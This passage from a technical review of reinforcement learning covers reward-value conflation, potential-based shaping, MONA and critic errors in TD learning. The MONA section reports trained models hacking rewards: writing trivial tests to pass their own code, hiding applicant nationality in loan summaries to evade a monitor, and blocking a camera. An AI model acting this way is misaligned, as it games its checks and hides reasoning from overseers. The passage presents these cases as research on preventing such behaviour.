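One possible repair is to change that model. Van Roy describes a version that scores each clip by its rewards plus a learned value for its last state, and fits both the reward and value functions to the choices. The value function can then capture anticipation that would otherwise end up in r̂. But Marklund and colleagues suspect that separating anticipation from reward perfectly may be too difficult, and their main theorem concerns the effect that a small amount of anticipation left in r̂ can have.

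### How slight conflation leads to the worst outcome

The example task has three states and never ends. The common state has a true reward of 0, the instrumental goal has −1, and the terminal goal has a large number M. In each state the agent can choose "move" or "stay". Moving from the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε. At the instrumental goal, the agent can stay indefinitely or move, which always takes it to the terminal goal. From the terminal goal it always returns to the common state.

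Policies are ranked by their average reward per step. The best policy always moves and spends a fraction ε/(1 + 2ε) of its time at each of the two goals. Its average is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average of −1.

Because the task has no discount, value here means the expected total by which future rewards exceed the best policy's average. Only differences in value matter, so the common state can be set to 0. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a conflation of 5% gives these numbers:

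| State | True reward r | Value V* | Learned reward r̂ at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.06 | 3.90 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.03 | 99.95 |

The learned reward for the terminal goal is almost exactly right and far higher than the learned reward for the instrumental goal. But each visit to the terminal goal sends the agent back to the common state, where it waits 100 steps on average. Always moving therefore earns an average of 1.02 per step under r̂, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 3.90. The policy that maximises r̂ stays at the instrumental goal and averages −1 per step under the true reward, although 0.97 was achievable.

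This happens only if the learner looks far enough ahead. A learner that counted only the next state's reward would leave the instrumental goal, because the terminal goal gives a reward of 99.95 and staying another step gives 3.90. Over a few dozen steps, however, staying throughout gives more total reward than leaving at once, because leaving leads to the long wait in the common state. A longer horizon therefore causes the failure here, though it would help if the reward were correct.

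By the theorem, for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximises r̂ has an average of −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof uses ε < β/3 and M > 9/β², so β = 0.05 requires M above 3,600 in the proof. These conditions are stricter than necessary. In the example above, where M is only 100, any β above about 0.02 is enough. If r̂ equals V* plus a constant, as in the theorem on short clips, M need only exceed (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is barely more than 1 when ε is small.

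### Where this is likely to happen

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

In many tasks that end on success, the agent can finish only once but can repeat the step before finishing. In A-B-C, for example, the agent can stay in B, but leaving C ends the episode.

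Marklund and colleagues' closest real example comes from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent trained on a learned reward played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video of the run shows that the learned reward was high as the agent moved up the ladder, which Marklund and colleagues take as a sign of conflation. Their interpretation is reasonable, but it is based on one agent in one game, and nobody has measured β in this case.

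They also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. In treatment, patients practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. A reward learned from therapists' choices would probably be high for the short abstentions, and the reward stops once the patient is cured, so the highest-scoring policy might repeat the first exercise forever. A developer who saw this would presumably fix it, but the policy might then repeat another intermediate step instead.

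The theorem on slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They also expect their definition to be too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact weighted average of r and V*. They therefore rely on an argument about how people choose to support the claim that conflation is common, and on a worked example to support the claim that it can be disastrous.

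### Paying for changes in value

Value in the reward can be useful. Developers often add rewards for progress because an agent learns slowly if the only reward comes at the end. This is called reward shaping, and it can fail in the way just described. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, an agent that earned reward for steering a bicycle closer to a goal learned to circle the goal without reaching it.

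Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and for a move from s to s′ add

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Over n steps the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the episode ends with a potential of 0, or goes on forever with a bounded potential, the total is −Φ(s₀) for every policy, so the best policy stays the best. An agent that moves in a circle gains on the way towards the goal and loses at least as much on the way back.

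The natural choice for Φ is the value function. In A-B-C, with Φ equal to the true values, moving from B to C adds 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and staying in B adds 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09. Leaving C adds −1, which cancels its true reward of 1. Every correct action now has a reward of 0 and staying has a reward of −0.09, so the agent can detect the mistake without waiting for reward information to propagate back from C. The conflated reward uses the same information about value, but it gives reward for being in a valuable state, while shaping adds reward for reaching one and subtracts it for leaving.

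Any potential Φ, even an inaccurate one, leaves the best policy unchanged as long as it stays fixed during training, although a poor one can slow learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose Q-values start at the potential. A bad potential therefore acts like a bad first guess, which experience gradually corrects. By contrast, a learner receives a conflated reward again on every visit, so experience reinforces it. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling by a positive factor, no other kind of change to the reward preserves the best policy in every environment.

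Some human feedback may contain value in this safer form. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, assume that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far its choices fall short of the best ones available. A reward model fitted to such judgments estimates the optimal advantage, Q*(s,a) − V*(s), where Q* and V* are the values under the best policy. This equals the true reward after shaping with Φ = V*. In A-B-C, it gives the 0 and −0.09 above.

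The apparent contradiction with the theorem that the fitted reward equals value comes from what each reward model can give credit to. Marklund and colleagues fit one number for each state, so the credit for a good move goes to the state it leads to, whereas Knox and colleagues fit a number for each action in each state, so the credit can go to the action itself. The two theories of judgement predict the same answers when both clips start in the same state and each move has only one possible outcome, because the value of the starting state cancels.

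A reward model of the second kind is safe only if it is accurate. The best action in every state should have an advantage of 0. If errors make the estimated advantages along a loop (a path back to its starting point) add up to more than 0, a long-horizon learner can gain by repeating the loop forever. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend skipping the long-horizon step and choosing the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state.

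### Optimising one step at a time

When a learned reward already includes the value of future states, a learner that maximises only the next reward avoids counting that value twice. Suppose the learned reward for each action in A-B-C is its true reward plus 0.9 times the true value of the next state. In B, the learned reward is then 0.9 for moving on and 0.81 for staying, so this learner moves on. A long-horizon learner with the same rewards would stay, because 0.81 on every step has a discounted total of 8.1, while moving on and then leaving C is worth only 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8.

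*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, turns this into a training method. An overseer, either a person or a model, rates each action by how useful it seems for the rest of the task. Training then maximises that approval plus any immediate reward, one step at a time. In TD terms, this sets γ to 0, which removes the critic's estimate from the target and leaves only r̂.

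If the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, this one-step choice is the one the Bellman equation gives, so the resulting policy is optimal. If it equals that state's value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both results assume the overseer's value estimates are exact.

Besides avoiding conflation, MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, in which an early action sets up a high but undeserved reward later. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards and changing only whether later rewards affected the training of earlier actions.

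In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A second model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but scored low on held-out tests. MONA earned a lower measured reward but scored higher on the held-out tests. These results held over ten runs per method on a set of 1,149 problems, 649 of them for training. The setting is somewhat artificial because the prompts described the model as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

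The second environment tested hidden signalling. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented data, the correct answer matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100%. Ordinary training produced summaries that described the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The monitor, another copy of the model, gave almost no penalties, but the decisions scored higher than cash flow alone allows. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, performance dropped sharply. MONA reached about the best score possible without nationality, and the swap made no difference. Each method had five runs.

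Only the third environment used an actual value function as the approval, that of a policy that behaves as intended, so it is the closest to the question here. An agent on a small grid earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box, and with a long enough horizon it blocked the camera. With noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without blocking.

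MONA does not prevent bad actions that earn a high reward immediately, such as hard-coding the expected test answers or flattering the user. The agent also has an incentive to make its actions look good to the overseer, and it will not learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first mistook for a blunder. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought monitoring those systems and fixing individual problems would be enough.

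The approval must also be a prediction rather than a measurement of what happened. When the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result to rate each loan summary, the hidden signalling came back. Correcting the overseer's judgement with real outcomes therefore risks restoring the incentive that the short horizon removed.

### A reward model that also works as a critic

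For language models, reward and value are easy to confuse because one network can estimate both. A reward model reads a response as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and can output a number after each one. Standard training uses only the number after the last token. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) also trains the earlier outputs to predict the score the finished response will get, a method called temporally coherent reward modelling.

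It adds two terms to the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The first is the squared difference between each earlier output and the final output, which serves as a Monte Carlo target. The second is the squared difference between each output and the next, which serves as a TD target with γ = 1 and no reward before the end. Both terms treat the later output as fixed, so training changes only the earlier one.

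The effect depends on the size of the model. Nikulkov measured how often a reward model picks the preferred response after reading half of each. With training, this rate rose from 60.1% to 88.9% for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 50.4% to 78.1% for a 4-billion one, but only from 52.3% to 57.6% for a 1.7-billion one. Accuracy on finished responses barely changed. The low starting figures also show that the paper's title overstates the case, because ordinary reward models are poor value functions unless they are trained for that purpose.

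A version trained on mathematics could also find mistakes in step-by-step solutions, although its training labels covered only final answers. It scored 44.9 on the ProcessBench benchmark, compared with 43.2 for the best earlier method with the same kind of labels. A much larger model trained on labels for every step scored 78.3.

Nikulkov then used one frozen model as both the reward model and the critic in PPO. This cut peak memory use by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, and a separate reward model gave similar scores. In a variant that trained a small add-on to serve as the critic, a judge model chose the resulting policy's answers 33.7% of the time and standard PPO's 34.3%, a difference easily explained by chance.

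PPO used only the final score as reward and treated the earlier outputs as predictions to compare with that score, so reward and value stayed separate. Using the output after every token as reward would conflate them. A response with a steady predicted score of 2 would then earn another 2 for each extra token, and the policy could gain by padding it, much as the Atari agent gained by waiting on the ladder. If a developer wants a reward at every token, the safe choice is the change in the output from one token to the next. With γ = 1, these changes add up to the final score, as in potential-based shaping.

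The method therefore makes the distinction clearer for a developer who knows which output is which, but it cannot remove conflation from the final score. If judges prefer a reply because of where they expect the conversation to go, the score already includes that expectation, and the two added terms train the model to predict it from the first token. Because the critic and the reward share one model, they also share the same blind spots. Nikulkov's own checks found that the earlier outputs only approximately match the expected final score. That expected score also depends on the policy that generates the rest of the response, so a frozen critic can become less accurate as the policy changes.

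## Errors a critic makes by learning from itself

Suppose the learned reward is exactly right, so r̂ = r for every state and action. If the critic stores a separate value for each state in a table, TD learning finds the true values given a fixed policy and enough data. But practical critics are neural networks with far fewer parameters than there are states, and they often learn from limited data collected by an older policy. Both cause errors, and bootstrapping can enlarge them or carry them to other states.

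### A critic that cannot represent the true values

A linear critic computes V̂(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …, where the features φ describe the state and training adjusts the weights w. It doesn't store a separate value for each state, so when it has fewer weights than states, usually no setting of the weights gives the true value everywhere. The gap between the true values and the closest ones the critic can produce is its approximation error.

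In the A-B-C example, suppose the agent always moves on and the critic cannot tell B from C, so it gives both the same value w. Monte Carlo training converges to the average of the returns from B and C, 0.9 and 1, so w = 0.95, and A keeps its correct value of 0.81. TD converges to the average of its two targets, 0.9w for B and 1 for C, so w = 0.909. This makes the value of A 0.9 × 0.909 = 0.818, which is wrong even though the critic has a separate entry for A. The root-mean-square error over the three states is 0.053 for TD and 0.041 for Monte Carlo.

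Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, showed how much worse TD can get. Their result covers TD(λ), a family of methods that runs from plain TD to Monte Carlo. An n-step target adds up n observed rewards and uses V̂ for everything after them. TD(λ) averages over all the n-step targets, with weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹ on each. At λ = 0 only the one-step TD target remains, and at λ = 1 the target is the full return. The critic's own estimates enter this average with a total weight of

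κ = γ(1 − λ)/(1 − λγ)

which *Policy evaluation from a single path* (2022) calls the effective discount factor.

The bound follows in a few lines. Let E be the root-mean-square error of the converged critic, counting each state by how often the policy visits it, and let E₀ be the error of the best fit the critic could produce. The average target differs from the true value only through the critic's own estimates, so its error is at most κE. The converged critic is the best fit to those targets, and fitting cannot increase distances, so the critic is at most κE away from the best fit to the true values. Hence E ≤ κE + E₀, or

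E ≤ E₀/(1 − κ) = E₀ × (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ)

A footnote in the 1997 paper gives a tighter version. The two parts of the error are at right angles, so Pythagoras' theorem applies and the factor drops to 1/√(1 − κ²). For γ = 0.9 the factors are:

| λ | Weight κ on the critic's own estimates | Original bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 5.5 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 1.9 | 1.14 |
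| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0, the original factor is 100 and the tighter one is 7.1. In the example with B and C merged, TD's error was 1.3 times that of the best fit, well inside the bound.

A higher λ therefore gives a better guarantee on the critic's final error. But Tsitsiklis and Van Roy noted that, in experiments, learning is often faster with λ below 1. Their proof requires a linear critic, a fixed policy, and updates that follow the states the policy visits. When the data come from a different policy, some amplification of error is often unavoidable. *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation* (2023) shows that in many such settings no method improves on the amplification of least-squares TD by more than a constant factor.

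### Leakage across a boundary

The bound limits the total error but does not show which states it affects. *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (Penedones, Vincent and colleagues, 2018) studies critics that blur a sharp boundary in value. Two points on opposite sides of a wall have almost the same coordinates, so a network tends to give them similar values, even though one may be next to a reward and the other a long walk from it. With Monte Carlo targets, this error stays near the wall. TD spreads it by using the blurred values as targets for nearby states, whose values then become targets for states further away. Penedones and colleagues call this leakage propagation.

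They proved that it must happen in a simple case. The states are 0, 1, 2 and so on. From any state above 0, the agent moves up one with probability p and down one with probability q = 1 − p, where p is less than one half. From 0 it always moves to 1. Every reward is 0, so every true value is 0. The critic can represent any value at states 1 and above, but its value at state 0 is stuck at a positive number u, as if a wall stood there with a reward behind it. At the TD solution, each state above 0 satisfies

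V̂(s) = γ[pV̂(s + 1) + qV̂(s − 1)]

Trying V̂(s) = uρˢ turns this into the quadratic pγρ² − ρ + qγ = 0. Only the smaller root keeps the values bounded:

ρ = [1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)]/(2pγ)

The error therefore shrinks by a factor of ρ with each step away from state 0. With p = 0.4, the discount factor makes a large difference:

| γ | ρ | Share of the error left ten states away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.001% |
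| 0.9 | 0.73 | 4.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 64% |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 95% |

As γ approaches 1, the critic gives every state the wrong value u. As γ approaches 0, the spread of error between states disappears, but the critic then predicts only the next reward. A Monte Carlo learner would value every state except state 0 correctly at any γ.

Penedones and colleagues explain the leak with a 2018 result by Ollivier. For policies that make each move as often as its reverse, TD minimises the squared error in the values, weighted by 1 − γ, plus the squared error in the differences between successive values, weighted by γ. In the chain the true values are all equal, so the second term is zero whenever the estimates are all equal, even if they are wrong.

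The experiments used a random walker in a two-dimensional space with walls and circular reward zones. A small network took only the walker's coordinates as input and learned from 100 trajectories of up to 2,000 steps at γ = 0.99. Simulating 1,000 trajectories from each point of a grid gave accurate values for comparison. One map had two separate rooms with a reward only in the lower one. Monte Carlo made errors in a narrow band along the wall, whereas TD overestimated much of the upper room, where the true value is 0, and seemed to underestimate the lower room. In an S-shaped corridor, value leaked through the walls on both sides into the middle stretch.

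TD's error fell sharply when the researchers changed the network's inputs by hand so that points on opposite sides of a wall were farther apart. Two learned representations reduced the error less but needed no knowledge of the map. One came from a classifier trained to judge how far apart in time two states were, and the other from predictions of the walker's average future position. Those predictions had to use Monte Carlo targets, because TD would have leaked there too. These experiments covered only random walks on small maps, and Penedones and colleagues do not claim that the remedies extend to inputs such as images.

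### Why the maximum of noisy estimates is too high

Q-learning also tends to overestimate values because its target contains max Q̂(s′,a′). The largest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, even when each estimate is right on average.

Suppose m actions in s′ all have the same true value, and their estimates have independent errors spread uniformly between −ε and ε. Rescale each error x to u = (x + ε)/(2ε), which is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of m such numbers is below u only if all of them are, which has probability uᵐ. Its density is therefore muᵐ⁻¹, and its mean is the integral of muᵐ from 0 to 1, which is m/(m + 1). Scaling back gives

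E[largest error] = 2ε × m/(m + 1) − ε = ε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

The excess is ε/3 for two actions, 0.6ε for four and 0.82ε for ten. The TD target is too high by γ times this amount. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) credits this result to Thrun and Schwartz (1993).

The overestimate then spreads to earlier states, as a reward error would. If every state in an endless task has four equally good actions and fresh errors of this kind, the average overestimate b satisfies b = γ(0.6ε + b), so b = 0.6γε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, b is 0.54, more than five times the largest single error.

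Taking the maximum over actions turns zero-mean noise in the critic's value estimates into bias, so this noise does not average out as noise in the reward does. With a tabular critic, the noise shrinks as data accumulate, but a neural network keeps some error however long it trains, so the bias can persist.

Overestimation does not always lead to bad choices. Adding the same amount to every Q-value changes no decision, as *ADDQ* (2025) points out. The harm comes from uneven overestimation across states and actions, which is likely in practice because a critic usually has much less data about some actions than others.

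### Using two critics

The usual remedy separates choosing an action from valuing it. Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two estimates, Q̂₁ and Q̂₂. To update Q̂₁, it finds the action a* that Q̂₁ rates highest in s′ and uses the target

r + γQ̂₂(s′,a*)

The two estimates swap roles at random. If their errors are independent, an overestimate in Q̂₁ can still determine which action is chosen, but it doesn't make Q̂₂ more likely to overestimate that action. When all the actions are equally good, the bias disappears.

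Double DQN, the 2015 neural-network version of Double Q-learning, uses an older copy of the same network as the second estimate. The copy shares many of the original's errors, so some overestimation remains. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the method still depends on the quality of its targets. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) instead trains two sets of Q-values, each learning from the other on different samples of stored experience. This method beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games and overestimated less. It ran 11% slower when the two sets shared most of their network layers, and a version with separate networks ran 25% slower.

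Double estimators also introduce an underestimation bias. When the actions differ in value, Q̂₁ sometimes selects a worse one, and Q̂₂ then gives it a correspondingly lower value, so the target falls below the true maximum on average. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) measured both biases on 1,000 random problems with ten states, five actions and γ = 0.99. Rewards lay between 0 and 1, so no true value could exceed 100. Q-learning overestimated values by 33 on average, and double Q-learning underestimated them by 16. Both still produced acceptable policies, because such problems have many nearly optimal policies.

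Many actor-critic systems, including TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic, go further and use the smaller of two critics' estimates in the target. For a single action whose two estimates have independent errors uniform on [−ε, ε], the smaller one is too low by ε/3 on average. This is the two-action result above with the sign reversed. The penalty is largest where the two estimates differ most, which is often where data are scarce. As a result, the agent tends to avoid actions it has rarely tried, including good ones.

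### How estimates can grow without limit

The errors described so far all settle at a finite size. But when a learner combines bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data (data from a policy other than the one it is evaluating), its estimates can grow without bound.

When a critic learns from its own estimates, its error can grow with each update, even with only two states. In this example, the first state leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. The critic has one weight w and gives the first state the value w and the second the value 2w. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0. If w starts at 1 and γ = 0.9, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the TD error is 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, w rises to 1.08. But this also raises the second state's value to 2.16, so the next target is 1.94. Each update at the first state multiplies w by 1.08,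 and after 100 of them w is about 2,200.

Updates at the second state instead move w toward zero. The target there is 1.8w and the estimate is 2w, so the error is −0.2w. The weight counts double in this state, so the update changes w by 0.1 × 2 × (−0.2w) = −0.04w, half the size of the increase at the first state. The estimates shrink only if the second state gets more than twice as many updates as the first. An agent that follows the process meets this condition because it passes through the first state once and then stays in the second, but a learner that samples both states equally often diverges. Monte Carlo targets would prevent the divergence because every return is 0. A table of values would also prevent it, because changing one state's value would leave the other's unchanged.

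Baird's 1995 example has the same structure with seven states and eight weights. Six states have values 2wᵢ + w₈, and the seventh has the value w₇ + 2w₈. All rewards are 0, so setting every weight to 0 gives the exact values. The policy under evaluation always goes to the seventh state and stays there, but the policy that collects the data goes to one of the other six with probability 6/7. When the seventh state has a higher estimated value than the other six, updates at those six raise the shared weight w₈, which raises the seventh state's value by twice as much. Only one update in seven happens at the seventh state, where it could lower that value, and the weights grow without limit.

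The example contains no maximum and no changing policy. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, White and White, 2021) traces the divergence to the weighting of states. Reweighting each update for the difference in action probabilities corrects the targets, but the updates still come from the states visited by the policy that collected the data. Under that weighting, a round of TD updates may not bring the estimates closer to the solution. Even when a TD solution exists, it can be arbitrarily far from the true values.

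Training on the states the policy itself visits is guaranteed to prevent divergence only for linear critics. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy built a three-state problem in which a nonlinear critic diverges despite being trained this way, though they called the critic "somewhat contrived" and left open whether neural networks could do the same.

Off-policy data are common because a replay buffer contains experience from earlier policies. Some methods have convergence guarantees for linear critics. Gradient TD minimises a well-defined error, and emphatic TD gives more weight to the states that matter under the policy it evaluates. According to Patterson and colleagues, practitioners often find these methods complex and their performance disappointing, and prefer ordinary TD with heuristics to keep it stable.

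### What bootstrapping gives in return

Despite these errors, people bootstrap largely because it lowers variance. In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo (2023) worked out how large this benefit is.

In the main illustration, a shop tests 100 versions of a web page. Visitors who click go to a common checkout page, where some of them buy. Monte Carlo estimates the value of each page from the sales to its own visitors. TD estimates the click rate for each page separately but pools the visitors from all 100 pages to estimate the purchase rate at checkout.

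Suppose each page gets 1,000 visitors, 10% of them click, and 10% of those who click buy. The true value of each page is then 0.01 sales per visitor. With the same data, the Monte Carlo estimate has a standard error of about 0.0031 and the TD estimate about 0.0010, so the TD estimate's squared error is about ten times smaller.

Cheikhi and Russo prove a general formula for this ratio. As data accumulate, the squared error of TD divided by that of Monte Carlo tends to a weighted average over the states s′ that can follow s. The average is of the fraction of visits to s′ that come after a visit to s, with more weight on states that the agent visits often after s and whose next step is more uncertain. In the shop, the fraction is 1 for the page itself and 0.01 for the checkout, with weights 1/11 and 10/11, so the average is 0.1, as above.

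TD is more accurate than Monte Carlo only if trajectories from different starting states reach a common state. Otherwise, the two methods give identical estimates. In a simulated problem with 120 steps and five states at each step, TD's squared error was about five times smaller than Monte Carlo's. For the difference in value between two starting states, TD's squared error was up to 100 times smaller. Once two paths meet, both estimates use the same value for everything that follows, so any error in that value cancels when they are compared. Since an agent chooses between actions by comparing values, the accuracy of the difference may matter more than the accuracy of either value alone.

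These results apply to values stored in a table and a fixed policy, and they assume the state contains everything relevant to the future. If the page version affects whether people buy at checkout, pooling visitors across versions biases the estimates. Adding the page version to the checkout state removes the bias but also removes the pooling, so TD does no better than Monte Carlo.

### Learning from targets that are still improving

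In the A-B-C table, the value at C was correct before B's value was updated from it. A neural critic usually starts learning the values of earlier states while its estimates for later states are still poor. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case in problems with H stages and a reward only at the end. Each stage has a separate two-layer network as its critic. After each batch of new episodes, all the critics take one gradient step together, using targets computed from their previous versions.

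At the first update, only the critic for the last stage can learn which action is better. The critic for the stage before it can start learning this at the second update, and the critic for the first of the H stages at update H. Li and colleagues show that even a rough estimate at one stage is a useful target for the stage before, and the targets for earlier critics improve as the later critics do. Taking the maximum over the next stage's estimates helps because the data come from random actions. Under a random policy, both actions at every stage before the last have the same value, so only the maximum reveals which one leads to better opportunities.

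After K updates, their bound on the error at any stage has the form

exp(−cK/H) + accumulated error

apart from a constant that is the same for all actions and so does not affect choices. Here c depends on the number of observed variables. More updates shrink the exponential term quickly, but they increase the accumulated error, which comes from limited data and limited network size. Ignoring logarithms, the part due to limited data grows as (K/H)^1.5 and falls with the square root of the number of episodes per update. Doubling the number of updates therefore takes about eight times as many episodes per update to keep this part from growing. Drawing more samples from the same stored episodes helps only up to a point.

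The theorem shows that a TD learner can succeed without fully fitting each stage before moving to the preceding one, which is closer to how practical systems train than most earlier theory is. However, it applies to a family of problems built for the proof, and because it is an upper bound, it does not establish that training longer makes a real critic worse.

### When the reward is wrong as well

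With a learned reward, these errors combine with errors in r̂. Return to state B, where r̂ overrates staying by e, and suppose that the critic's estimates also carry fresh independent errors, uniform between −ε and ε. The average estimate for moving on is 0.9, because C has only one action and so no maximum to inflate its value. Staying leads back to B, where the agent chooses between two actions. If both have an average estimate of 0.9, their maximum averages 0.9 + ε/3, and the average target for staying is

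e + 0.9 × (0.9 + ε/3) = 0.81 + e + 0.3ε

Staying therefore comes to look better than moving on when e + 0.3ε exceeds 0.09.

| Reward error e on staying | Critic error ε above which staying looks better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 0.09 | 0 |

A reward error of 0.06 and a critic error of 0.15 together change the agent's choice, though neither would alone. The overrated action's value is raised both by the extra reward on each step and by the inflated maximum in the state it returns to. If the critic also fails to distinguish B from similar states, some of the overestimate spreads to those states too.

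A double estimator removes the 0.3ε error at the tipping point but not the reward error e, because both critics learn from the same r̂. Taking the smaller of their two estimates does not remove e either. At e = 0.2, two perfectly converged critics both assign a value of 2 to staying forever, so the smaller estimate is also 2.

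## When a critic's error changes what the policy learns

The agent in the last calculation took the action with the highest critic estimate, so any error that changed the order of the estimates changed its behaviour. Many systems use the critic less directly. How much harm an error does depends on whether the critic is a baseline for a measured return, part of the estimate of how good an action was, or the quantity the policy maximises.

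### Baseline, bootstrapped advantage and objective

Policy-gradient methods change the policy's parameters after each action by an amount proportional to

∇ log π(a|s) × Â

Here ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. Â estimates the action's advantage, or how much better it was than the policy's average action in that state.

If the critic is only a baseline, Â = G − V̂(s), where G is the full observed return. On average, the term containing V̂ contributes nothing. Summing over the actions gives

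Σ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) V̂(s) = V̂(s) ∇ Σ π(a|s) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. An error in V̂(s) therefore makes individual updates noisier but leaves their average unchanged, however large the error is. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, give a more general condition. A baseline may use any extra information that, given the history so far, is independent of the action about to be taken. This excludes anything that happens later in the same episode.

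A bootstrapped advantage replaces the observed return with the TD target, so Â = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s). Write u(s) for the critic's error, V̂(s) − V(s). The average of Â is the true advantage plus γE[u(s′)] − u(s). The −u(s) term cancels as before, but γE[u(s′)] depends on where the action leads, so it biases the policy towards actions that lead to states the critic overrates.

In the A-B-C example, suppose the agent is in B and moves on or stays with equal probability, and always moves on after that. The true return is 0.9 for moving on and 0.81 for staying. The table shows how much each sampled action changes the policy's preference for moving on, where ∇ log π is 0.5 for moving on and −0.5 for staying.

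| Critic | Update after moving on | Update after staying | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| V̂(B) = 0.9 (correct), either use | 0 | 0.045 | 0.0225 |
| V̂(B) = 1.1, as a baseline | −0.1 | 0.145 | 0.0225 |
| V̂(B) = 1.1, in a bootstrapped advantage | −0.1 | 0.055 | −0.0225 |

When the critic is used as a baseline, its overestimate makes the updates more than five times as noisy, but the policy still learns to move on. In the bootstrapped advantage, the overestimate gives staying a target of 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, so the policy learns to stay.

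When the critic is the objective, the policy climbs Q̂ itself. Q-learning takes the action with the highest estimate. Soft Actor-Critic, which trained the simulated robot arm described earlier, adjusts the policy along the slope of Q̂. If Q̂ = Q + u, the policy maximises

Σ π(a|s) Q̂(s,a) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + Σ π(a|s) u(s,a)

The last sum is the average error over the actions the policy chooses, and training increases it as readily as the true value. As with an error in the learned reward, the loss is at most the overrating of the chosen action â plus the underrating of the best action a*:

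Q(s,a*) − Q(s,â) ≤ u(s,â) − u(s,a*)

One large overestimate among a thousand actions can therefore decide what the policy does, by the same selection effect that makes the maximum of noisy estimates too high. The agent may never have taken the overrated action, because Q̂ can be computed for an action without trying it. With the other two uses, the policy updates only on actions the agent took.

### Generalised advantage estimation

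Most actor-critic training of language models uses an estimate that lies between the Monte Carlo and bootstrapped advantages. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, adds up TD errors with shrinking weights:

Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

where δ_t is the TD error at step t. At λ = 0, only the first TD error remains, which is the bootstrapped advantage. At λ = 1, the sum is the Monte Carlo error G − V̂(s_t), so the critic is only a baseline. Lower values of λ reduce variance by giving less weight to later TD errors.

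Substituting V̂ = V + u shows how the critic's errors enter:

error in Â_t = −u(s_t) + γ(1 − λ)[u(s_{t+1}) + γλu(s_{t+2}) + (γλ)²u(s_{t+3}) + …]

The first term has no effect on the average update. The weights on the other terms sum to γ(1 − λ)/(1 − λγ), the effective discount factor κ that limited the critic's error under TD(λ).

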